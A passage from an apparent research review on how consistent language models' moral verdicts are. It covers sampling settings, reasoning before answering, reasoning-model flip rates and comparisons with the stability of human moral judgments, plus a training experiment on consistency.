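They chose the cutoff by looking at a histogram of the variances, but the exact choice didn't affect the result. The five discarded averages had standard deviations of 2.28 to 2.76 and the highest one they kept was 1.85, so any cutoff in between would have excluded the same five. However, a model that picked from the seven answers at random would have a standard deviation of 2.0 and could have passed. The high values may have little to do with temperature, because half of the instructions reversed the scale. A model that always answered "7" would alternate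 between the strongest agreement and the strongest disagreement, for a standard deviation of 3.

### Which settings to report

A report should give the temperature used for each consistency score. If the model doesn't accept a temperature, the report should say so and give the reasoning effort instead. Listing the temperature as "default" is not enough, because defaults differ between providers and can change over time, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used defaults to match ordinary use, but acknowledges that providers may not disclose them.

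Top-p also affects measured consistency, because it limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. If a model's answer is split 90/10 between "yes" and "no", a top-p of 0.8 would remove every "no", even at a temperature of 1.

The other details to report are the exact model version, the dates of the queries, the provider and any router, the number of runs per prompt, and whether a verdict is a single answer or a majority vote. Researchers who run an open model themselves can add the number format, the hardware and the batch size.

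The best temperature depends on the purpose. A study of what users experience should use the same temperature as the product. A study of wording should not rely on temperature 0 alone, because a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split then look the same. Sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 shows the difference, and for one-word answers the formula at the start of this section converts the results to any lower temperature.

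## Reasoning before the verdict

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because their developers trained them to. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It changes how a model reaches a verdict and how to measure the probability of that verdict.

### An average over reasoning paths

When a model answers in one word, the probabilities of its first token give the verdict distribution. When it reasons first, that token only begins the reasoning. If $r$ is one of the reasoning texts the model could write about question $x$, the probability of verdict $v$ is

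$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, r)$$

As with other long answers, the researcher has to estimate this sum by sampling complete responses.

Suppose the invented model reasons about wording D, "Should I be the one to tell my friend that their partner is unfaithful?" In 40% of its responses, the reasoning focuses on the friend's right to know, and the probability of "yes" is then 95%. In the other 60%, it focuses on whether the partner should confess first, and the probability of "yes" is 5%. Overall, the model says "yes" 41% of the time, but a researcher who reads the token probabilities just before the verdict in any one response will see either 95% or 5% instead of the overall rate.

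The variance of a single verdict in this example is 0.242, and 80% of that comes from differences in the reasoning the model writes. Lowering the temperature for the verdict alone would hardly reduce it. At a temperature near zero, the model would always follow its reasoning, and the share of "yes" would move from 41% to 40%.

### Why reasoning might steady a verdict, or unsettle it

Reasoning could steady verdicts by bringing out the facts that matter. If the model starts by restating the problem in its own words, the user's phrasing should have less influence on what follows. *Principled Under Pressure* offers some support. Small models that were told to think about what was at stake before acting made choices closer to their own moral judgments. OLMo-3's probability of breaking the rule was 0.112 lower after this reasoning than after an unrelated writing task cut off in the same way. However,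 reasoning also reduced rule-breaking when the scenario put no pressure on the model, so part of the effect may be general caution. The experiment measured a shift in the average choice, not how much choices varied.

Reasoning could also make verdicts less consistent. An early sentence about loyalty makes further sentences about loyalty more likely, so a small chance difference at the start can grow. A longer text can also include more considerations, some of which favor the other verdict. *Wrong and More Confident* tested models on a graduate economics exam and compared their answers across five rounds. Adding a misleading passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent. Models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, but only because they repeated the same wrong answer more often.

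Reasoning can also increase agreement on wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested the same models with and without a reasoning chain on five benchmarks. Two independent wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the models used reasoning.

A third possibility is that the reasoning does little because the model has in effect already chosen an answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked Qwen3 models to compare entities by a numerical property. In many of the reasoning texts its researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two reasoning texts were still 5.6 times as similar as texts about different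 questions. This is limited evidence of an early choice, because texts about the same question share a topic and changing one sentence can reverse a conclusion. Neither study used moral questions.

### Reasoning models and the Reddit posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on 1,200 posts, some original and some edited, under three instruction formats. The overall flip rate was 19.4%.

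| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 17.2% |
| Claude with extended thinking | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.9% |

Reasoning didn't stop these models' verdicts from changing with presentation. The paper also contrasts the 19.4% with the 12.4% of verdicts that flipped when ordinary models judged edited posts. But the 1,200 posts are split equally among four verdicts, so fragile verdicts make up a much larger share than in the full collection. A simple average of the main study's flip rates for the four verdicts is about 36%, although those rates are inconsistent with the study's overall figure. The reasoning models may therefore have been no less stable than the ordinary ones. The two groups also consist mostly of different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

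Three of the models show their reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,831 texts. The researchers used a judge model to detect self-checking, such as testing a conclusion against the facts or considering another interpretation, and it found self-checking in 45.8% of the texts. When all the texts about a post across the three formats showed self-checking, the verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when none did.

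Self-checking may not cause instability, because hard dilemmas could cause both. Models tended to check themselves on the same posts. When one model did so, the others did too 85.2% of the time. Suppose half the posts are easy, with 80% agreement, and half are hard, with 35%. Suppose also that models check themselves on 90% of the hard posts and 10% of the easy ones, and that checking has no effect on agreement. Agreement will then be 39.5% on posts with checking and 75.5% on posts without it, almost exactly the published contrast.

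QwQ-32B was the least stable of the four models, with a flip rate of 26.9% for surface edits, compared with 12.9% to 21.2% for the others. It checked itself in 63% of its texts and often changed direction with "but wait". This kind of reasoning may make its judgments less stable, but QwQ also differs from the others in size and training.

A better test would instruct the model to check its answer instead of observing whether it does. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a benchmark for bias toward inaction, includes suitable prompts. In one, the model is told only to reason step by step. In another, it is told to give a tentative answer, the strongest case for the opposite answer in one sentence, and then a final answer. Giving one model both prompts repeatedly on the same dilemmas would separate the effect of checking from the difficulty of the dilemma.

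### Putting the explanation first

Ordinary models can also be told to explain themselves before giving a verdict. A model writes from left to right, so its explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the two orders on 100 unaltered posts and four models. Overall, 22.8% of verdicts differed between the two orders. The rate was 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% for GPT-4.1, 27% for DeepSeek V3 and 30% for Qwen2.5-72B.

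Most of these changes offset one another. The share of verdicts that blamed only one party fell from 71.0% to 67.2%, a drop much smaller than 22.8%. Some of the changes are due to chance, probably more than in the full collection, because this sample also has equal numbers of the four verdicts.

The 22.8% measures disagreement between two procedures, and either procedure could be perfectly consistent with itself. A researcher would have to repeat each one on identical prompts and on paraphrases to find out which gives steadier verdicts.

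### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids the differences in size and training that complicate the QwQ result. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* made this comparison with the crossed questions described earlier. The table gives the change in each bias when reasoning is turned on. The letter effect is a pull toward the label "A", and the spread is how much a model's stance varied between versions of the rating question.

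| Model and reasoning setting | Median reasoning tokens | Word | Position | Letter | Verdict attachment | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 8,000-token budget | 639 | +0.12 | +0.19 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | 476 | +0.52 | +0.17 | +0.32 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | 656 | −0.07 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 191 | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.34 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
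| GPT-5.5, low | 59 | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 161 | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low | 65 | +0.17 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high | 229 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.07 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low | 0 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | 65 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.20 | −0.03 |

The four Claude models started with negative position effects, so the positive changes in that column are improvements. Sonnet 4.5 had the largest word effect, −0.70, and reasoning removed roughly three-quarters of it. Opus 5 improved on every measure. Its letter effect went from −0.32 to +0.02 and its verdict attachment from +0.05 to −0.02. At maximum reasoning, all of its average biases were small. Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its position effect but kept its word effect.

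The GPT models followed no common pattern. In an ordinary test with "yes" printed first, GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no apparent bias without reasoning (+0.01), but a bias toward "yes" appeared at low effort (+0.19) and high effort (+0.11). Luna's apparent bias barely changed (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Huang concludes that reasoning changes these biases but does not remove them.

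A simpler explanation for Luna may be that it improved mainly where it reasoned. Even at high effort, it skipped reasoning on 62% of the yes-or-no questions, but on only about 21% of the questions with letters. The word effect is measured on the yes-or-no questions, and verdict attachment on the questions with letters. Other settings had even less effect on the amount of reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in more than 96% of responses at low effort, and giving Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens produced a median of seven tokens of reasoning.

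The last column is the closest to a paraphrase test. At the highest setting, the spread between versions fell in all seven models, but the drop was clearly distinguishable from zero only for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In separate tests of two open models, reasoning cut the spread from 0.40 to 0.18 in Qwen3.6-35B but left it unchanged in Nemotron, whose yes-or-no biases grew.

Reasoning also made many of the models more decisive, which can make a bias look smaller than it is. In Huang's fitted curves, Haiku's word effect at an exact tie is about −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. The average improved because reasoning narrowed the range of dilemmas on which the model wavers. For Opus 5, the effect shrinks only from −0.48 to −0.34 at an exact tie, but from −0.41 to almost nothing at a moderate stance of 0.2. The curve for Opus 5 at maximum reasoning is uncertain because only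 7 of 18 dilemmas were close to a tie. Some of the bias might return on a new set of harder dilemmas.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Experiments that measure paraphrase consistency directly give mixed results. In Madur's comparison of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave matching verdicts on all ten paraphrase pairs without reasoning and on nine with it. The other three models' scores didn't change. On ten sets of scenarios that varied only a person's background, such as nationality or age, reasoning seemed to help. DeepSeek's verdicts differed within three sets without reasoning and within one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one. Each test had only ten items, so neither result is strong evidence.

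Turning reasoning on changed 1% of the majority verdicts for both Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen3.5. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, so these figures partly reflect how much each model reasoned. But Gemini averaged 532 tokens and still changed only 1% of its verdicts, so length doesn't fully explain the differences.

*Same Question, Different Answers* found a clearer benefit from reasoning on questions with known answers. Six Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent across paraphrases on average when they reasoned at length, but many answers still changed.

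Reasoning can make choices more or less uniform, depending on the model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compared seven model families with reasoning on and off in decisions about which patient should receive care. DeepSeek-v4-Pro chose Patient A 32.8% of the time without reasoning and 1.7% with it. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%, slightly closer to an even split. The other five families chose Patient A at most 5% of the time with or without reasoning. These rates pool many cases, so they don't separate random variation from differences between cases.

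The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varied only the reasoning effort on 285 prompts, with four samples of each. More effort made several models less likely to put protecting someone ahead of comparing the consequences, but there was no uniform trend. Inserting a passage of reasoning that gave protection priority made that choice more likely. The style of argument can also matter. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training that rewarded decisive argument more than halved the flips caused by option order.

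The effect of reasoning can depend on the wording. An earlier study found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason by default. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the comparison with four newer models and several prompts. In the trolley problem, the gap came from the question "Should I...?", which led GPT-4o to refuse. When the question was "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models gave mostly utilitarian answers. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing one to his death, reasoning models still tended to be more utilitarian. Experiments on reasoning therefore need to test several wordings with and without reasoning, and to run each combination repeatedly. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a reaction to one phrase for an effect of reasoning.

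## How stable human moral judgments are

Consistency scores have no natural pass mark, so it helps to know how people do on similar tests. People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same moral question twice. Only a few studies have measured how often, mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which a character can save several people by killing one.

### The same people, asked again

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) surveyed 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Each time, the participants gave a yes-or-no answer about each of five sacrificial actions. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66.

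Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one person would die so that five could live, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters renamed. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The ratings changed in 49% of cases, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases, the person switched between favoring and opposing the act, and in another 11%, the rating moved onto or off the midpoint of the scale.

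The average correlation was again 0.66, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Helzer and colleagues correlated averages over five dilemmas, where some random changes cancel out, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. A retest correlation, like the intraclass correlation, depends on how much people differ from one another. The dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs had the fewest reversals (8%) but the second-lowest correlation (0.61). The one about smothering a baby to save a group in hiding had more reversals (12%) but the highest correlation (0.74). The share of reversals is therefore easier to compare with a model's flip rate.

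Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are far-fetched. Retest correlations for other moral questionnaires range from 0.44 to 0.82, according to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions more often, asking participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session included 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs recurred in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, each recurring pair appeared twice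 per session. Nearly everyone in that study agreed on three of the recurring pairs, and the other three were controversial.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a person made the choice they made more often. In the second study, it averaged 99% or more on the clear pairs and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. This score cannot fall below 50%, and someone who chose at random 20 times would average about 59%, because one patient usually gets chosen more often by chance. The noise-floor formula, $2p(1-p)$, converts stability into a figure closer to a flip rate. After allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person would differ roughly 20% of the time on a controversial pair and 1% to 2% on a clear one.

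| Study | People | Timing | Questions | Retest correlation | Answers that switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helzer and colleagues | 122 | At least 8 days apart | 5 dilemmas, yes or no | 0.66 | – |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 288 | 6–8 days apart | 6 dilemmas, rated 1 to 7 | 0.66 | 14% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 sessions in 2 weeks | 3 controversial choices | – | About 20% |
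| | | | 3 clear choices | – | 1–2% |

The invented model gives the same judgment 78.7% of the time when the wording is fixed, so it is about as consistent as these people were on the controversial pairs.

### Changes of mind and close calls

Changing a moral judgment is not a fault if the person has thought of a good reason to change it. To test whether such reasons explained the changes they saw, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third session. A reasoned change should last, but people who had reversed a rating between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again. People would switch repeatedly like this if they, much like a model, had a roughly fixed chance of giving either answer to a close dilemma.

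Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. People often misjudge why they changed an answer, so these self-reports are weaker evidence than the repeated switching.

Close calls explain more of the instability. For each participant in the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimated how much weight the person gave to each detail, such as time on the waiting list. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when their own weights gave the two patients similar priority. People also took longer when they chose against their usual answer. On one pair, for example, they took 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. So people, like language models, are least consistent when the alternatives are nearly tied.

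### One person and the crowd

Individuals can give stable answers even when they disagree with one another. For one controversial pair of kidney patients, 53% of all choices favored the first patient, so answers from two different people would match about half the time. Two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time. For the other two controversial pairs, answers from different people would match 53% and 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement in the group came from people holding different views rather than from individuals changing their answers.

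Another analysis by Boerstler and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained models to predict people's choices and compared the predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. However, the same-person models were each trained on a single session, while the different-person models were each trained on all of a person's sessions. Less data makes predictions noisier, which lowers the same-person figure. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule reached only 88.6% by the single-session method. The repeated questions are better evidence that people agree with themselves far more than with others.

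A group's average moral judgment is more stable than its members' individual judgments because individual changes partly cancel out. If 14% of 288 people (about 40) switch sides on a dilemma, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, the share in favor typically moves by only about two percentage points.

Many model studies use such an average as their human baseline. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, compares models with the average responses of a representative sample of US adults. This comparison can show whether a model leans the same way as the public, but a model whose answers vary more than the average may still be more consistent than a typical person. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also plots human choice rates beside its models' stances, but calls the human rates "context, not a target".

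Differences between people's moral ratings can be mistaken for inconsistency within one person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists ratings of short moral scenarios by people and by GPT-4o-mini. For a scenario about a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.46 among people and 0.14 for the model. The human figure mostly reflects differences of opinion, while the model's reflects variation in one model's answers. A fair comparison would need several ratings of the same scenario from each person.

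### How people react to rewording

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on harmless rewording. GPT-4 wrote paraphrases of questions on topics such as euthanasia. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because their meaning had subtly changed. One of the three asked whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship was the government's "responsibility", while the original asked whether the government should provide one. Then 81 people each answered every paraphrase of one question per topic.

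Large models from 2023 and 2024 were at least as consistent as these people, but the scoring favored the models. Moore and colleagues used a divergence similar to the one behind question-form consistency, and calculated it from token probabilities for models but from single answers for people. A model that gave two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% under every paraphrase would get a perfect score, while a person with the same leaning would sometimes give the less likely answer and look inconsistent. Sampling one answer per paraphrase from the model would have made the scores comparable.

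Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a clearer difference between people and AI models in a study with 490 participants. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could change which action they chose. People showed no such tendency, and according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, this was also true in more naturalistic situations. Individuals could still have changed their answers in opposite directions, however, without producing an overall bias in the group.

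Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that earlier research on framing had always shown different versions to different people, so it could not measure how many people would change their answers. If approval is five percentage points higher in one group, perhaps 5% of people would change their answer, or 25% would change one way and 20% the other. Their own study showed several versions to the same people, and they conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

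Comparisons between groups can still measure the average shift. McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on positive and negative framing, such as describing an outcome as lives saved or lives lost. When different people saw each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. An effect of 0.22 means the average person shown one description gives a higher rating than about 59% of people shown the other.

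The way people are asked about two acts can change which one they judge more moral. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found this in six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*.

Changing the moral term has smaller effects but is less clearly harmless. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) had 740 people judge 15 stories using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The averages for the four words ranged only from 5.45 to 5.81 on a nine-point scale. For stories about disgusting or victimless acts, the word changed the strength of the judgment but did not move the average across the midpoint.

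Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that small differences can still be meaningful. They had 660 people judge dilemmas using several terms and varied whether the act was legal. Legality affected ratings of "impermissible" almost twice as much as ratings of the other terms. If people understand "impermissible" partly as a legal word, it is reasonable for them to answer differently when asked about it, and this should not count as inconsistency.

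People also notice small changes that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* changed a scenario about debts so that the person paid them off before buying food for their children. The average human rating dropped from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. A model whose ratings barely respond to such a change could do very well on a paraphrase test, so a comparison with people should include edits that ought to change the verdict.

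### Why the figures are hard to compare

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two runs of a model on the same unaltered post would give different verdicts about 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the model. The human figures of 14% and 20% are higher, but they come from different questions, many of which were chosen because they are hard.

Retesting people also introduces effects that are absent from independent model calls. People may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent. Renaming characters and shuffling details reduces this effect but can't rule it out. People may also learn something between sessions, get tired or have a bad day, which makes them look less consistent.

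Human studies also lose their least careful participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 people and analyzed 288, after removing those who failed attention checks or didn't return. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for their second study and analyzed the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. The people who remain are probably more consistent than the general public. The equivalent for AI models would be to exclude those that often give unreadable answers.

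Lowering the temperature can make a model's repeated answers disagree at a lower rate than any found in people, so comparing models with people is more informative for rewording than for repeated sampling. The best test would give people and models the same checked paraphrases and answer options, collect single answers from both, and calculate pairwise disagreement in the same way.

### Which standard to apply

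Matching human consistency is a modest standard, though some would say it is all anyone can fairly ask of a machine trained on human writing. People expect more consistency from one another than the human figures show. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that leaders who change a moral stance come across as hypocritical, whereas nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next. They also consider it unacceptable that a test based on a single dilemma would classify about one person in seven differently a week later.

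Using experts as the benchmark might not raise the standard much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that framing and scenario order affected professional philosophers' judgments of familiar dilemmas no less than other people's.

One reason to demand more consistency from a model than from a person is that a model advises millions of people. If it answers a question a million times and gives its less common verdict in 5% of cases, 50,000 people get the opposite advice to everyone else. But a million human advisers would contradict one another far more often on a controversial question, as the kidney choices suggest. Scale is a bigger concern for sensitivity to wording, because different phrases sway different human advisers, so their quirks partly cancel out, while a model's quirk affects every user who phrases the question that way.

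How stable moral judgments need to be also depends on the stakes. Boerstler and colleagues think 80% to 90% stability may be enough for choosing between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly say an airplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, though they admit it isn't clear how reliable moral judgments need to be.

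Another approach is to accept variation only on open questions. People come close to this pattern. Their judgments are almost perfectly stable on the clear kidney pairs and much less stable on the controversial ones. Moore and colleagues add that consistency is sometimes the wrong goal, for example when a model simulates a varied population of users. Deciding which questions are open is difficult. Disagreement among people is a convenient sign, but people can agree because most of them share a prejudice, or disagree because a minority disputes something that deserves a firm answer.

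Variation can also be unfair on an open question. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick a different one each day without contradicting themselves, but Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients care about the result. An adviser who sees the claims as equal could consistently say that both choices are defensible. If a model has to pick one, a random choice at least treats users alike, whereas a choice that depends on phrasing favors some users over others.

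The three standards give different results mainly on hard cases. On the clear kidney pairs, people repeated their choice at least 98% of the time, so a model that is only 90% consistent on equally clear questions would fail all three.

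## What consistency says about the quality of judgments

A model that answers "no" to every moral question is perfectly consistent, so a high consistency score does not show that a model's judgments are good. A low score does mean that some of its answers are wrong, provided the questions have right answers.

### What a flip proves

Suppose that two wordings ask the same question and that one verdict is right for both. If a model gives different verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the model's error rates under the two wordings over a whole set of such questions, and let $F$ be the flip rate. Every flip includes at least one error, so

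$$e_1 + e_2 \ge F \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{F}{2}$$

When only two verdicts are possible, a model's average error rate is half its flip rate plus the share of questions it gets wrong under both wordings. A consistency test can't detect errors repeated under both wordings, so a model with a flip rate of 20% can have an average error rate anywhere from 10% to 90%. With a flip rate of zero, the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%.

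Collecting many answers to one question gives a slightly tighter lower limit on the model's error rate than the disagreement rate does. In the invented data set, 40 of 50 answers are "yes". If the same verdict is right for all five wordings, the model is wrong either 20% or 80% of the time. From its 35.2% disagreement across wordings, we could infer only that it is wrong at least half that often, or 17.6% of the time. Without wording D, it is wrong either 7.5% or 92.5% of the time.

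Faulty paraphrases weaken the limit. If a share $g$ of the pairs deserve different verdicts, the average error rate is only certain to be at least $(F-g)/2$. The 24.3% flip rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for changes in point of view implies an average error rate of at least 12% if every retelling deserved the same verdict as the original, but at least 7% if one in ten deserved a different one.

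### Are accuracy and consistency related?

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are "independent problems". Their evidence is the SaGE scores and accuracies of nine models on two benchmarks with known answers. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four continuations of a passage makes sense.

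The correlation between accuracy and consistency, recalculated from the table, is 0.62 for HellaSwag and 0.28 for TruthfulQA. With only nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The 95% intervals run from −0.07 to 0.91 and from −0.47 to 0.80, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a strong one. The lack of a significant correlation therefore does not show that accuracy and consistency are independent.

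The HellaSwag correlation is also hard to interpret. Among the five OPT models, accuracy rose with size from 31% to 71%, while SaGE fell from 0.164 to 0.146. The other four models were more accurate than all five and much more consistent, with SaGE scores of 0.29 to 0.56. The correlation therefore comes from the gap between the two groups. Neither benchmark tests moral judgment.

Comparing models with one another also does not show whether a single model's unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues found a clear link on ordinary factual questions, where semantic entropy identified the wrong answer in a pair about 79% of the time. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found almost no link on TruthfulQA. There the figure was 58% for Qwen2-7B and between 55% and 60% for all four models they compared, where guessing would give 50%. Their explanation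 is that models produce misconceptions with high confidence, so the spread of the answers is a poor indicator of error.

Cho and colleagues' method may have contributed to the low figure. They studied right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark, and the spread of a model's own answers is weak evidence of which supplied answer is correct. The models were also small and old (one was GPT-2, from 2019). But the explanation is plausible, and it applies to morality. If a prejudice is common in the training text, a model can repeat it under every wording, as it can a misconception. Consistency tests are good at catching errors that come from hesitation but often miss errors that the model has learned thoroughly.

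### Raising consistency by training

Another way to study the connection is to make a model more consistent and see what else changes. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, although they were trying to improve the moral judgment of Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, by rewarding good arguments.

The study used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, after a logic program had confirmed that no action could fulfill both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, and training reinforced the arguments the model preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

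The researchers compared the trained model with the original model, which they tested with and without four worked examples in its prompt. They chose the examples either at random or to discourage the faults under test.

| | Original | Trained | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Verdict flips with option order, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
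| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

The first two rows use the MoralChoice scenarios, and the next three use 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice. Training more than halved the order flips on ambiguous scenarios and made the advice more direct, but it barely changed how often the model sided with the person telling the story. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 percentage points.

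Siding with both narrators in the same conflict is inconsistent, unless nobody was at fault. So the experiment shows that a model can be stable under one kind of change but not another. The trained model was also less stable on a different task, choosing the better of two arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

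The worked examples had more extreme effects than training. Four random examples reduced order flips on ambiguous scenarios further, but the share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 81.4%. The targeted examples reduced both order flips and siding with the narrator, so the two can improve together, but acceptance of the framing still rose. The DeepMind researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question.

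The exact rates of framing acceptance are unreliable because the model graded its own replies. By its own grading, 5.2% of the original model's replies accepted the framing, but a larger model put the figure at 54.3%. The larger model also recorded a rise after training, to 58.6%. The rates for order flips, siding with the narrator and fables don't depend on a judge model.

The experiment covers one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. Two variants, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, had about the same rate of order flips as the main version but sided with the narrator 4 to 5 points more often. Choosing the moral of a fable may test reading comprehension as much as moral judgment. The training also had little chance to reduce errors through consistency alone, because ambiguous scenarios have no agreed answer, and on the clear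 ones an order flip rate of 1.2% shows only that at least 0.6% of answers are wrong.

### Edits that ought to change the verdict

A paraphrase test can't distinguish steady judgment from inattention to detail, but small edits that ought to change the verdict can.

The earlier example about paying off debts was one of 30 short moral scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. The researchers changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to alter its meaning. They had 374 people in the US rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both.

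| Original action | Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor | "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

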